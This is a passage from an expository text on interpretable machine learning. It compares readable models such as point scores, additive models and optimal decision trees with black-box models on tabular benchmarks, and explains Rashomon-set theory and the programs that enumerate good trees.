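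In 2020 Struck and colleagues tested the score on 2,111 more patients. They concluded that one hour of EEG was enough for patients who scored 0, since fewer than 5% of them would later have a seizure. Patients who scored 1 needed about 12 hours, and those who scored 2 or more needed at least a day. The score's developers also led this study, so it is weaker evidence than a test by an unconnected group. Unlike Gage's original table for CHADS2, though, it gave a length of monitoring for each total.

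### Additive models

Rule lists and point scores cut a continuous measurement such as age into a few bands. A generalized additive model (GAM) uses a curve for each input instead. To make a prediction, it adds up the heights of the curves at the patient's values and converts the total into a probability. A point score is a special case in which every curve is a step function with whole-number values.

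The explainable boosting machine, which Microsoft Research developed, is a modern way to fit such curves. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, describe how it works:

1. The program takes one input and fits a very small tree, which uses only that input, to the errors that the model is still making.
2. It adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that input's curve and moves on to the next input. It goes round all the inputs many times. Because every input gets only a small step at each turn, two related inputs, such as height and weight, tend to share an effect.
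3. It looks for pairs of inputs that matter in combination and adds a term for each, which people can view as a heat map.
4. It repeats the whole process on different samples of the data and averages the curves.

The result has no proof of optimality, but people can inspect every part of it. The best-known example of what inspection can reveal comes from the 1990s, when a group of researchers in the United States tested methods for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate method. But a rule-learning program trained on the same data produced a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die, although doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their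 death rate below that of other patients. A hospital that sent them home because of this pattern would have removed the care that produced it. The group decided against using the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see.

In 2015 Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research and colleagues fitted a GAM with pairwise terms to these records, which covered 14,199 patients. Its curves again showed asthma lowering the risk, and chronic lung disease did the same. This time the researchers could correct the effects directly. Because the model is a sum, an expert can set the asthma term to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other terms. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining would be worse, because related inputs could take over part of its effect.

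Editing the model takes someone with the right knowledge. Doctors caught the asthma effect because it contradicted what they knew, but they might have accepted an equally false pattern that looked plausible. Accuracy on past records can't confirm that an edit is right. Patients with asthma in those records did die less often, so correcting the model would probably make its measured accuracy slightly worse.

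Liyanage and Thayasivam tried an automatic way to change which inputs a model relies on. They trained explainable boosting machines to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, and chose the training settings partly by how much the rate of positive predictions differed between men and women. Sex fell from the fourth most important input to the tenth, while the AUC fell only from 0.929 to 0.928. The drop in importance does not prove that the gap in positive predictions closed, since other inputs, such as occupation, can carry much of the same information.

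### What the search costs

Computing time grows quickly with the number of inputs. In 2021 Rudin and colleagues reported that optimal trees could be found in about ten minutes for problems with up to thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no variables. Optimal point scores for a problem of similar size took up to an hour. Continuous measurements such as age are the main difficulty, because the program needs a separate yes-or-no variable for every threshold it considers. A handful of measurements can turn into hundreds of variables. Analysts can limit the program to a few thresholds, such as every fifth birthday, but this may leave out the best one.

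Explainable boosting machines handle larger data sets. Liyanage and Thayasivam needed 22 seconds for a small heart disease data set and almost eight minutes for credit card fraud data. With better settings, the income model took 26 seconds to train instead of 240 and was just as accurate.

Expert time is often the larger expense. An expert has to decide what would make a model readable in the field, choose the inputs, and check the result. Rudin and colleagues describe a typical case, in which a physician starts with more than 70 variables and gets a score that uses only one of them. She then has to tell the program that age should count and that false alarms must stay below 20%, and run it again, which is tedious if each attempt takes an hour. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding variables by hand for a score before RiskSLIM helped him. Rudin argues that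 for high-stakes decisions this effort costs less than a flawed model, but admits that many organisations have no analysts trained to do it.

The last limit is how much a reader can keep in mind. Rudin cites George Miller's estimate of about seven items at once, which is a rough guide and not a tested limit for rule lists. Long lists are harder to use than their length suggests because each rule applies only to people whom all the earlier rules missed. To understand a prediction from rule 30, a person has to check that the first 29 do not apply. When only one outcome needs a reason, Rudin suggests a model that predicts that outcome if any one of a large set of conditions holds. A lender could refuse a loan for any of hundreds of conditions, such as "at least four bad past trades", and show a refused customer the one that applied to her.

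Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, measured how much predictive performance a model loses as it becomes easier to read. They started with a formula for loan default that multiplies together powers of 42 inputs. The whole formula is visible, but few people could follow it. They scored each version by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.10 for a random one on these data. Keeping only the most important inputs, seven in the version they print, barely lowered the area, from 0.886 to 0.885. Keeping only the direction of each input's effect lowered it to 0.642, and turning the formula into a point score with yes-or-no conditions lowered it to 0.329.

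That last figure shows how much a crude conversion to a point score can lose. It is weak evidence about the best score an algorithm could find, because Lumadjeng and colleagues split every continuous input at its median and did not search for better thresholds or points, as RiskSLIM or FasterRisk would.

They also asked 36 people to rate the versions of two of their models. The respondents found every simplified version easier than the formula, but they disagreed about which they would use. Those in finance or risk most often chose a sentence listing which inputs should be high or low, while AI researchers mostly chose the point-based versions. Readability evidently depends on the reader's job as well as the model's length.

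The seven-input loan formula also has a problem that is hard to see among 42 inputs. Six of its inputs, such as the interest received so far and the time since the last payment, describe an existing loan, so a lender deciding on a new application would have none of them. The seventh is income, and the formula treats a high income as a sign of default.

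## Whether readable models lose accuracy

Rudin wrote that on structured data with meaningful columns, after good preprocessing, there is often no significant difference between complex models, such as neural networks, and much simpler ones, such as logistic regression or rule lists. Her 2019 article calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and readability, which leaves open that there sometimes is one. People who argue about her first premise tend to confuse it with two stronger claims. DARPA's 2016 call came close to claiming that readability always reduces accuracy, and some of Rudin's admirers treat her as claiming that it never does.

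DARPA illustrated its view with a chart of learning performance against explainability, with deep learning at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end. Rudin pointed out that the axes had no units and that the chart plotted no data. She also asked which algorithms could have produced it. She wrote that it would hardly be fair to compare CART, a decision tree algorithm from 1984, with a neural network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. She is right that the chart gives no evidence for DARPA's view, though the view could still be true.

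Readable models are restricted in form, and a flexible black box can reproduce any of them, so with unlimited data and perfect training the black box would never be less accurate. It can be less accurate when data is limited and noisy, because it overfits more easily. The size of the difference on the kind of data that a bank, hospital or court has is therefore what matters.

### Early comparisons

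In 1993 Robert Holte, a computer scientist at the University of Ottawa, tested rules that use a single input. His program tries each input, divides its values into ranges, predicts the most common outcome in each range, and keeps the input whose rule makes the fewest errors. He compared it with C4, a leading program for building decision trees, on 16 data sets that researchers commonly used. On almost all of them the one-input rules were only about three percentage points less accurate. The small gap surprised people at the time, but it may be due as much to the data sets as to the rules. Many of the data sets were small, and if one input carries most of the signal, a more complex method can't improve accuracy much.

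FICO's 2018 contest, which asked for a black box and an explanation of it, tested models on one realistic problem. Entrants received 10,459 records of applicants for home equity lines of credit and had to predict who would fall seriously behind on payments. A team from IBM Research won first prize with a short set of if-then rules. Rudin's team at Duke won a separate recognition award from FICO for an additive model, which sorts the inputs into ten groups, computes a small risk score for each, and combines the scores into one. Readable models therefore won both awards, although the judges scored explanations as well as accuracy.

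Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues published a much broader review in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology* in 2019. It covered 71 studies that compared logistic regression with machine-learning methods for predicting a clinical outcome. The typical study had 1,250 patients and 19 candidate predictors. The reviewers sorted the studies' 282 comparisons by risk of bias. A comparison was at high risk if, for example, the researchers had given the two models different predictors or validated them improperly.

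In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference in AUC between machine learning and regression was zero on a logit scale, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.18. If the regression had an AUC of 0.75, that interval would put the machine-learning method between about 0.71 and 0.78. In the 137 comparisons at high risk of bias, machine learning was ahead by 0.34, which would raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. Much of the apparent advantage of black boxes in medicine therefore came from comparisons at high risk of bias. But the interval for the low-risk comparisons is wide enough to include a gap that would matter in practice, and most of the data sets were too small for flexible methods to perform at their best.

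In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Andrew Bell and colleagues trained readable models and black boxes on two policy problems, one in education and one in housing, and measured how accurate each model was and how well people understood it. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. They also found that the readable models were not reliably easier to understand, which counts against a different premise of Rudin's argument. Two problems are too few to support a general conclusion about accuracy.

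### The benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

More recent comparisons use many more data sets and much stronger black boxes. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks and kept the 51 that represented real prediction problems and met their quality standards. They trained 16 kinds of model on these, including the explainable boosting machine, the additive model with one curve per input and some pairwise terms. Most of the others were black boxes, including gradient-boosted trees (hundreds of small trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it) and several neural networks. The team tried up to 200 random settings for each tunable model and also tested ensembles, which average the predictions of several versions of the same model. The leaderboard had 44 entries, with up to three versions of each kind of model.

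| Entry | Elo | Average rank (of 44) | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, a neural network (tuned, ensembled) | 1569 | 8.5 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM, boosted trees (tuned, ensembled) | 1532 | 9.9 | 8.3% |
| Explainable boosting machine (tuned, ensembled) | 1292 | 20.6 | 14.4% |
| Random forest (default settings) | 1000 | 33.1 | 21.0% |
| Linear or logistic regression (tuned, ensembled) | 919 | 35.6 | 30.6% |

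Elo is a rating system from chess. Each data set works like a set of matches between models, and the model with the lower error wins. A lead of 400 points means expected odds of 10 to 1. Erickson and colleagues set the default random forest's rating at 1000. RealMLP leads the explainable boosting machine by 277 points, so it should win about 83% of the time. The explainable boosting machine should beat linear regression about 90% of the time.

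Elo and average rank don't measure the size of a win, so a model that is ahead by 0.0001 on every data set wins every match. Improvability better reflects the size of the difference, because it is the percentage by which the best model's error is lower than the given model's, averaged over the data sets. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC. On the home-equity data, the explainable boosting machine has an AUC of 0.799 and the best model 0.801, so the errors are 0.201 and 0.199 and the improvability is about 1%.

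This measure can mislead too. On a data set about airline customer satisfaction, the AUCs are 0.986 and 0.995, a gap of only 0.009, but the error falls from 0.014 to 0.005, so the improvability is about 64%. A few data sets like this can raise the average a lot, so the 14.4% in the table doesn't mean that a typical lender or hospital would cut its errors by a seventh by switching to a black box.

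Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared twelve readable methods with each other on 216 data sets. They tested nine on 137 problems with a numerical outcome and seven on 79 problems with a yes-or-no outcome, with some methods in both groups. For numerical outcomes, the explainable boosting machine ranked first, ahead of symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Plain linear models were near the bottom. For yes-or-no outcomes, the explainable boosting machine had a slight lead, and the others were too close to rank, except for naive Bayes, which was weak. GOSDT's optimal trees were about as accurate as ordinary greedy trees and much smaller, but took about a hundred times as long to train.

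Billa and colleagues included no black boxes, so their study can't show how much accuracy readable models give up. It does show that a readable model's accuracy depends heavily on which kind the analyst picks. They also tried to predict the best method from features of the data, such as its size and how far the classes overlap. This worked for numerical outcomes but failed for yes-or-no outcomes, which include most of the decisions that concern Rudin, so for those an analyst has to try several methods.

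The strongest black boxes have improved since TabArena appeared. Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained in advance on a huge number of artificial tables. Given a new table, the network reads the training rows and predicts the missing outcomes without further fitting. Prior Labs, which develops one of these models, reports in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) that its model ranks first of 89 methods on the current TabArena leaderboard. The model's strongest version beats RealMLP, the leader in the 2025 table, on 96% of the data splits.

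The ratings on the current leaderboard aren't comparable with those in the table above, because Elo ratings depend on the opponents, which have changed. A 96% win rate also doesn't measure how large the wins were. The gap between the explainable boosting machine and the best black box has almost certainly grown since 2025, but these figures don't show by how much. The figures also come from a vendor reporting on its own product.

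The lead is smaller on data that more closely resemble practice. TabArena splits its data at random, so the test cases come from the same source as the training cases. In practice, a hospital may use a model trained on data from other hospitals, and a bank always applies a model to later years than those it was trained on. Prior Labs reports that on a harder benchmark whose splits reflect such differences, carefully tuned conventional neural networks still do best on grouped data, data ordered by time and large tables, though the new model comes close. Earlier foundation models had fallen clearly behind on such data. Large leads on random splits can therefore shrink in use, but readable models would not necessarily overtake the black boxes.

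Billa and colleagues put readable models through a harsher change by leaving a quarter of the range of outcomes out of the training data and testing on that quarter. The explainable boosting machine and symbolic regression stayed at the top of the ranking, while decision trees and regressions with many squared and multiplied terms dropped.

### Where the gap is

Averages over 51 data sets matter less to a lender or a doctor than results on data like their own. Erickson and colleagues report the AUC for each data set. In the table below, the black box is the best single kind of model on each data set. This overstates its performance a little, since someone choosing a model in advance wouldn't know which would do best.

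| What the model predicts | Records | Logistic regression | Explainable boosting machine | Best black box | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble repaying home-equity credit | 10,459 | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 | 0.002 |
| Serious late payment | 150,000 | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.002 |
| Credit card default | 30,000 | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 | 0.004 |
| Bad credit risk, German bank | 1,000 | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.009 |
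| Onset of diabetes | 768 | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.844 | 0.004 |
| Readmission of diabetes patients | 71,518 | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.672 | 0.007 |
| Customers leaving a company | 5,000 | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.932 | 0.008 |
| Accepting a coupon offered in a car | 12,684 | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 | 0.045 |

The home-equity data appear to be the records from FICO's contest, so the contest result seems to have held up through seven more years of progress in black-box models. In the two smallest data sets, German credit and diabetes onset, the AUC varies by about 0.02 from one random split to another, which is more than the gap between readable and black-box models.

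Logistic regression is often far behind. On the data about departing customers, it trails the explainable boosting machine by 0.108, more than ten times the gap between the explainable boosting machine and the best black box. A developer who compares a black box only with a plain regression would conclude that readable models lose a lot of accuracy, when most of the loss comes from forcing every effect into a straight line.

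The coupon data are the clear exception. The outcome there probably depends on combinations of factors, such as the kind of shop, the time of day, the passengers and the driver's habits, and a model with only pairwise terms can't express every such combination. These data come from a 2017 paper on readable rule sets that Rudin co-wrote. The gap is also sizeable on software fault data, where the explainable boosting machine has an AUC of 0.736 and the best black box 0.765.

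The gap can be much larger when the data contain little noise. One TabArena problem is to predict how loud a wing section is in a wind tunnel, which follows from physics. The explainable boosting machine's typical error is 1.94, about 80% larger than the best black box's 1.07. On a data set of people's medical insurance costs, which depend on many things that nobody recorded, the explainable boosting machine has the lowest error of any single kind of model. This fits Rudin's claim about noisy records, since a more flexible model can't improve predictions much when little of the outcome can be predicted from the columns provided.

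Even the explainable boosting machine is only loosely a readable model. Its tuned and ensembled version averages several fitted models, and some TabArena data sets have more than 1,000 columns, which produces too many curves for a person to read. The 16 kinds of model do not include rule lists, point scores or optimal trees, which Rudin recommends most often for tabular data.

### What 0.01 of AUC is worth

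Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 would default, and refuses the 200 with the highest predicted risk. A readable model has an AUC of 0.80 and a black box has 0.81. The AUC alone does not determine how many errors each model makes at this cut-off, so estimating the errors requires an assumption about the scores, usually that those of defaulters and good payers follow two bell curves of equal width.

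| | AUC 0.80 | AUC 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters refused | 102 | 105 |
| Good payers refused | 98 | 95 |
| Defaulters accepted | 98 | 95 |
| Total errors | 196 | 190 |

For every 1,000 applicants, the black box catches about three more defaulters and accepts about three more good payers. If a default costs the lender $10,000 and a good loan earns $1,000, that is worth roughly $30,000. For a bank with 100,000 applicants a year, the gain is about $3 million, which could easily pay for a specialist team. A small lender with 1,000 applicants a year might spend more than the gain on software and audits. If the gap were 0.002, as on the home-equity data, the black box would catch about one more defaulter in every 2,000 applications. If it were 0.045, as on the coupon data, it would catch about 13 more in every 1,000.

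High-stakes decisions aren't only about money. If the errors are missed cancers, three fewer per 1,000 patients is a strong reason to use the black box, provided the gain holds up in the hospital that would use it. Rudin's other premises favor the readable model, which could prevent as many errors if it let staff notice a handful of wrong entries per 1,000 files. Whether staff would notice them has to be tested in practice, because a benchmark treats every entry as correct.

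An organisation can use different models for different cases. Tong Wang, who was on Duke's team in the FICO contest, proposed a hybrid system in 2019. Her program takes a trained black box and searches for a small set of rules that match or nearly match its accuracy on some of the cases. Cases that fit a rule get that rule's prediction, and the black box handles the rest. The user can give up some accuracy to have rules cover a larger share of cases.

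In the lending example, suppose the readable model and the black box make the same number of errors on 700 applicants, and the readable model's six extra errors all fall among the other 300. Sending only those 300 to the black box removes all six, and the other 700 people still get a decision they can check. If the extra errors were spread evenly across all applicants, sending 300 to the black box would remove only about two. So it is worth finding out where the extra errors occur before giving up on a readable model.

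A hybrid uses a black box for the cases that no simple rule can handle. In high-stakes work, these are likely to include many borderline cases, so many of the people with the most reason to contest a decision would get an opaque one. The organisation would also still have to maintain and explain the black box, though for fewer people.

### Disputes about the tests

The measured accuracy gap between readable models and others depends on how much effort researchers put into each model. In TabArena, the explainable boosting machine (Elo 1202) and LightGBM (1206) are practically tied with default settings, but tuning and ensembling raise the explainable boosting machine by 90 points and LightGBM by 326. A study that used only default settings would therefore miss the clear trade-off that appears after tuning and ensembling. A study can also exaggerate the trade-off, as in Rudin's example of comparing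 a decision tree from 1984 with a modern neural network. In 2025, Kruschel and colleagues avoided this exaggeration by comparing seven kinds of additive model with seven other common methods on twenty data sets, and they found no strict trade-off.

The choice of data sets matters as much. While building TabArena, Erickson and colleagues rejected many standard data sets because they were tiny, artificial, made from images or unsuited to a random split. Of the 142 tiny data sets whose publication date they could find, only four were from after 2010. Small, old data sets favour simple models, and Holte's test and many later comparisons relied on collections that contain them. Billa and colleagues excluded artificial data sets from their collection, but it still includes many small ones. Erickson and colleagues disclose that several of them develop black boxes on the TabArena leaderboard, including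 RealMLP and an early version of TabPFN.

Rudin's deeper objection is that all of these tests hold the data fixed, so they leave out what analysts learn from a readable model as they correct the data. She argues that this learning can matter more than a small difference in accuracy between algorithms.

Rudin's main example is a project for Con Edison, New York's electricity company, in the late 2000s. The company wanted to know which of Manhattan's tens of thousands of manholes were most likely to catch fire or explode, so that it could inspect them first. The records included cable data going back to the 1880s and trouble tickets that dispatchers had typed as free text. The researchers had to work out from the tickets which incidents were serious and which manholes they involved. Rudin has said that better handling of the data improved the ranking, while more complex algorithms barely did.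 With a readable model, the engineers could also see which factors it used and say which of them made no sense.

The pneumonia study supports her too, because researchers could see and correct the misleading asthma effect in a readable model. Erickson and colleagues concede that their benchmark leaves out feature engineering (creating better inputs from the raw data) and that including it could change the ranking.

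These examples are weaker evidence than the benchmarks, though. They come from people who already favoured readable models, and nobody knows how well a black-box team would have done with the same engineers and years of work. Such a team could also improve its inputs, and Rudin accepts that an explanation can expose some data problems, such as the X-ray network's reliance on the word "portable". A fair test, which none of the benchmarks above provides, would give two teams the same raw records and experts, restrict one to readable models, and score both on data from later years.

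Until someone runs that test, the accuracy losses measured on fixed data are the best guide. On noisy records about people, such as credit files, a carefully fitted additive model usually comes within 0.01 AUC of the best black boxes of 2025. The loss is several times larger when the outcome depends on combinations of many inputs, and larger still when the inputs nearly determine the outcome. The loss from using a short rule list or point score is less certain because the large benchmarks don't include comparisons between those and the strongest black boxes. No one can reliably predict the best method for a yes-or-no outcome from the characteristics of a dataset, so an organisation that wants to know its own gap has to fit both readable and black-box models to its own records and test them on cases from a later period.

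## Why many good models may include a simple one

Readable models may be nearly as accurate as black boxes on noisy records because many different models fit such data about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. Rudin and her colleagues at Duke have tried to prove this, partly so that analysts can judge beforehand whether a search for a readable model is worth the effort.

### Breiman's observation and his conclusion

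In 2001 the Berkeley statistician Leo Breiman published "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures". He observed that many different models often have about the same minimum error on a data set. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Breiman used it to criticize statisticians who fit one model and then treat it as a description of how nature works. Two statisticians could fit different models to the same data, find that both pass the usual checks, and draw different conclusions about causes.

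In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) show the effect in the loan records from FICO's 2018 contest. They trained several kinds of model, then scrambled one input at a time and measured how much each model's loss (its penalty for wrong predictions) rose. A large rise means the model relies heavily on that input.

| Model | AUC | Outside risk estimate scrambled | Recent credit inquiries scrambled | Share of revolving credit in use scrambled |
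|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.789 | +18% | +1% | +3% |
| Support vector machine | 0.799 | +15% | +1% | +12% |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | +2% | +2% | +23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 0.806 | +1% | +8% | 0% |

The differences in AUC are smaller than the variation between test samples, yet the models rely on quite different facts about the borrower.

As Rudin (2025) recounts in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Breiman also wrote that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors". He called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. Rudin thinks Breiman reached this view because the only simple models he considered were linear ones and the trees his own greedy program, CART, could build. Computers of the time could not search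 for the best small tree.

Bruce Hoadley, one of Breiman's commentators and a designer of credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), had already seen evidence against the dilemma. He reported that every model he fitted with 27 to 36 inputs performed the same on test data. His scorecard also slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that Hoadley's case was an exception. Rudin argues that such results are the norm for noisy data and that Breiman's Rashomon effect explains why.

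### The Rashomon set and the Rashomon ratio

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models in a class whose training loss is close to the lowest:

Rashomon set = all models f in the class with L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ

Here L is the training loss and θ (theta) is a margin that the analyst chooses. If the best tree in a class gets 30% of the training cases wrong and θ is 0.02, the Rashomon set contains every tree in that class that gets at most 32% wrong. With 1,000 training cases, that means up to 320 errors, compared with 300 for the best tree.

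The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the Rashomon set. If the class has 10,000 trees and 50 of them make 320 errors or fewer, the ratio is 0.5%. If the models' weights can take any decimal value, the class has infinitely many models, so Semenova and her co-authors compare volumes instead of counts. The ratio depends on the class and θ as well as the data.

### From many good models to a simple one

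The more good models a class has, the more likely a simpler class within it is to contain one. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 models in a class are good, or 1%, and the simpler class is 526 models drawn at random. The chance that all 526 are bad is about 0.99^526, or 0.5%, so the simpler class almost certainly contains a good model. If only 100 of the 100,000 were good, the same confidence would take 5,156 draws.

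Real simple models are not a random sample of complex ones, as Semenova and colleagues acknowledge. Their main theorem therefore replaces the random draw with assumptions about how the two classes relate. The complex class might be all linear models, for example, and the simpler class might be point scores with a few whole-number weights. The argument runs as follows:

1. **Smooth loss.** Assume that similar models have similar losses. Formally, if two models are a distance d apart, their losses differ by at most K × d for some constant K.
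2. **A large set.** Assume that the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a ball, meaning every model in the complex class within some distance δ (delta) of a central model.
3. **Good approximation.** Assume that for every good complex model there is a simple model no more than δ away.
4. The central model of the ball is good, so there is a simple model within δ of it. That simple model lies inside the ball and therefore inside the Rashomon set.

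If several balls fit into the set without overlapping, each contains its own simple model. According to standard learning theory, models from a simpler class are less likely to overfit, so their training loss is a better guide to their loss on new cases.

Suppose the lowest loss is 0.30, θ is 0.02 and K is 1. By the first assumption, every model within 0.02 of the best one has a loss of at most 0.32, so a ball of radius 0.02 around it always fits in the Rashomon set. If simple models come within 0.02 of every good complex model, one of them must be in the set, however few good models there are. If they only come within 0.05, the proof needs a ball of radius 0.05, which fits only if the loss stays low over a wider region. A large Rashomon set therefore matters when the simple class approximates the complex one loosely, but the result depends heavily on the approximation assumption in either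 case.

Semenova and colleagues concede that most of their conditions are not simple to verify for the methods and data that analysts use. Logistic loss is smooth in the required sense if distance means the largest gap between two models' scores. The error rate is not, because a tiny change in a score can flip a prediction. Mathematicians have proved approximation results for some pairs of model classes.

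The models these theorems call "simple" may also be hard to read. In the counting version, a simpler class is just one with fewer models, so 526 neural networks drawn from 100,000 would qualify. In the ball version, the simpler class is less able to fit arbitrary data, which is closer to readability but not the same. Good approximation can require a very large model. For a smooth function of d inputs, the error of a step function on a fixed grid shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of steps. With ten inputs, halving that error takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as many steps. The good tree that the theorem guarantees could therefore have thousands of leaves.

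### The test on 52 data sets

Semenova and colleagues looked for the predicted pattern in 52 data sets from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection researchers often use for comparisons. For 38 classification problems, they used decision trees from one to seven questions deep and estimated the Rashomon ratio at each depth by sampling 250,000 trees at a time. For 14 problems with a numerical outcome, they used polynomials of degree one to eight. They plotted each class's lowest training error against its Rashomon ratio.

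As the trees get deeper, the training error at first falls while the ratio stays about the same or grows. Beyond a certain depth, the error barely falls and the ratio drops steeply. The plot looks like the Greek capital Γ, and all 52 data sets showed the whole shape or part of it. The corner of the Γ marks the smallest class that fits the training data about as well as the largest one. On new cases, models from that class did at least as well as those from the larger classes.

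The drop is steep partly because adding questions to a tree creates far more bad trees than good ones. The more useful finding is that extra depth often stopped helping early. A corner at depth three means a tree with at most eight leaves, which most people can read, but a corner at depth seven could mean 128 leaves.

The group also ran five standard methods, ranging from logistic regression to random forests, on the 38 classification problems. Wherever the Rashomon ratio was large, the methods' accuracies were within about five percentage points of each other, and none of the methods lost much accuracy on new data. But the methods sometimes performed alike even when the measured ratio was small.

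A "large" ratio in these experiments was about 10^-37 percent, or one good tree in 10^39. A random sample would need more than 10^39 trees to be likely to include a good one, so the counting argument gives no practical help here. With 15 yes-or-no inputs, however, there are more than 10^120 ways to fill in a tree seven questions deep, so a ratio of one in 10^39 still leaves more than 10^80 good trees. The ratio also depends on how many useless trees the class contains, so it is a poor absolute measure of how easy a problem is.

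The margin is a more serious weakness. Semenova and colleagues set θ at 0.05 for the classification problems, which allows 50 extra errors per 1,000 cases. In the lending example, the gap between AUCs of 0.80 and 0.81 was about six errors per 1,000. A simple model could therefore belong to the Rashomon set in this experiment and still be much worse than a bank or hospital would accept.

They advise analysts to start by running several different standard methods, which takes little effort and doesn't require measuring a ratio. If the methods perform about equally well, there are probably many good models, and the harder search for a readable one is likely to succeed. If the complex methods clearly perform better, the analyst should consider a more complex class of models.

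### Why noise favours simple models

The existence theorem does not explain why so many data sets have large Rashomon sets. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, attribute this to noise, meaning randomness in the outcomes. Two people with identical records may differ in whether police arrest them within two years, because one finds a job and the other doesn't. Their argument has four steps:

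1. **Noise makes the loss more variable.** Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of people. The variance of its errors is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. If chance flips 20% of the outcomes, the model is wrong about 26% of people and the variance rises to 0.19.
2. **More variable losses make training results less reliable.** The possible gap between training error and error on new cases grows with the square root of the variance. In this example, the main term in the bound grows by almost half.
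3. **The analyst responds by simplifying.** Cross-validation reveals the overfitting, and the analyst switches to a simpler class. When the researchers added noise to four real data sets, the tree depth that cross-validation selected went down.
4. **A larger share of the simpler class is good.** Suppose 200 of 20,000 deep trees are good, but 10 of 200 shallow ones are. The ratio rises from 1% to 5%. Measurements on 19 data sets agreed with this, and the researchers proved it for trees under certain conditions on the leaves and the inputs.

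The analyst now has a simpler class in which a large share of the models are good, so by the existence argument, an even simpler class may also contain good models.

The researchers also found a more direct effect of noise. They flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 data sets and each time listed the good decision trees up to four questions deep. On average, the number of good trees rose with the noise. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets comes mostly from experiments like these.

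The third step supports simplicity more than readability. Noise also reduced the best number of trees in a boosted ensemble, but an ensemble of 50 trees is hardly easier to read than one of 100. The reason to simplify also weakens as the data grow, because the main term in the bound shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of records. It is ten times smaller with 100,000 records than with 1,000. A national lender with millions of noisy records therefore has less reason to simplify than a hospital with a few hundred.

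Rudin restricts the noise argument to problems with uncertain outcomes. In image recognition, the label is almost deterministic because the photograph itself shows whether it contains a chair. She puts language in the same group and accepts that very complex neural networks dominate both fields. The wind-tunnel measurements on which the additive model did badly are a similar case in tabular data. Some clean data sets still have many good models. For example, almost any method can classify the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard image data set, because the classes are so far apart.

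Some explanations imitate a black box with a simpler model. A trained black box always gives the same prediction for the same inputs, so its predictions have no noise. Rudin and colleagues point out that copying a complicated fixed function with a simple one generally involves a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, even if a simple model could predict the real outcomes as well as the black box does. On noisy data, it may therefore be easier to replace a black box with a readable model than to explain it with one.

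### Listing the good models

A good simple model can be hard to find even when one exists. CART rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set, even after many runs on different samples of the data. But programs can now list the whole Rashomon set for some kinds of readable model.

TreeFARMS, which Rudin's group published in 2022, was the first program to find every small decision tree that performs nearly as well as the best one. The user sets a margin and a penalty for each leaf, and the program returns every tree whose penalised error is within that margin of the lowest. One such set for the COMPAS records contains 1,365 trees. Later programs approximate or sample the equivalent sets for additive models and point scores.

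The number of candidate trees makes this difficult. With only 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are about 8.4 × 10^18 trees up to four questions deep, and the time and memory the exact programs need grow exponentially with depth and the number of inputs. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster program, PRAXIS, that may miss some good trees.

PRAXIS works with an error budget. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, each leaf counts as 10 errors, and a quick method finds a tree with a total of 370, counting both errors and leaves. A 3% margin makes the budget 381. For each possible first question, PRAXIS quickly estimates the total for a good tree on each side of the split. If the estimates are 160 and 235, they add up to 395, which is over budget, so PRAXIS drops the question. If they are 150 and 225, it keeps the question and lists every tree for the left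 side with a total of up to 381 − 225 = 156. It then does the same for the right side, and raises a side's budget if it finds a tree with a lower total for the other.

An estimate that is too high can make PRAXIS drop a question that leads to good trees. In tests by its developers, Heile and colleagues, PRAXIS still recovered almost all of the set of good trees, using orders of magnitude less time and memory than earlier programs. They also prove that, with a suitable estimator, the work per listed tree grows only polynomially with the number of inputs and the depth. The total work still depends on the number of good trees, which is largest for the noisy data sets that favour simple models.

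### The same person, different answers

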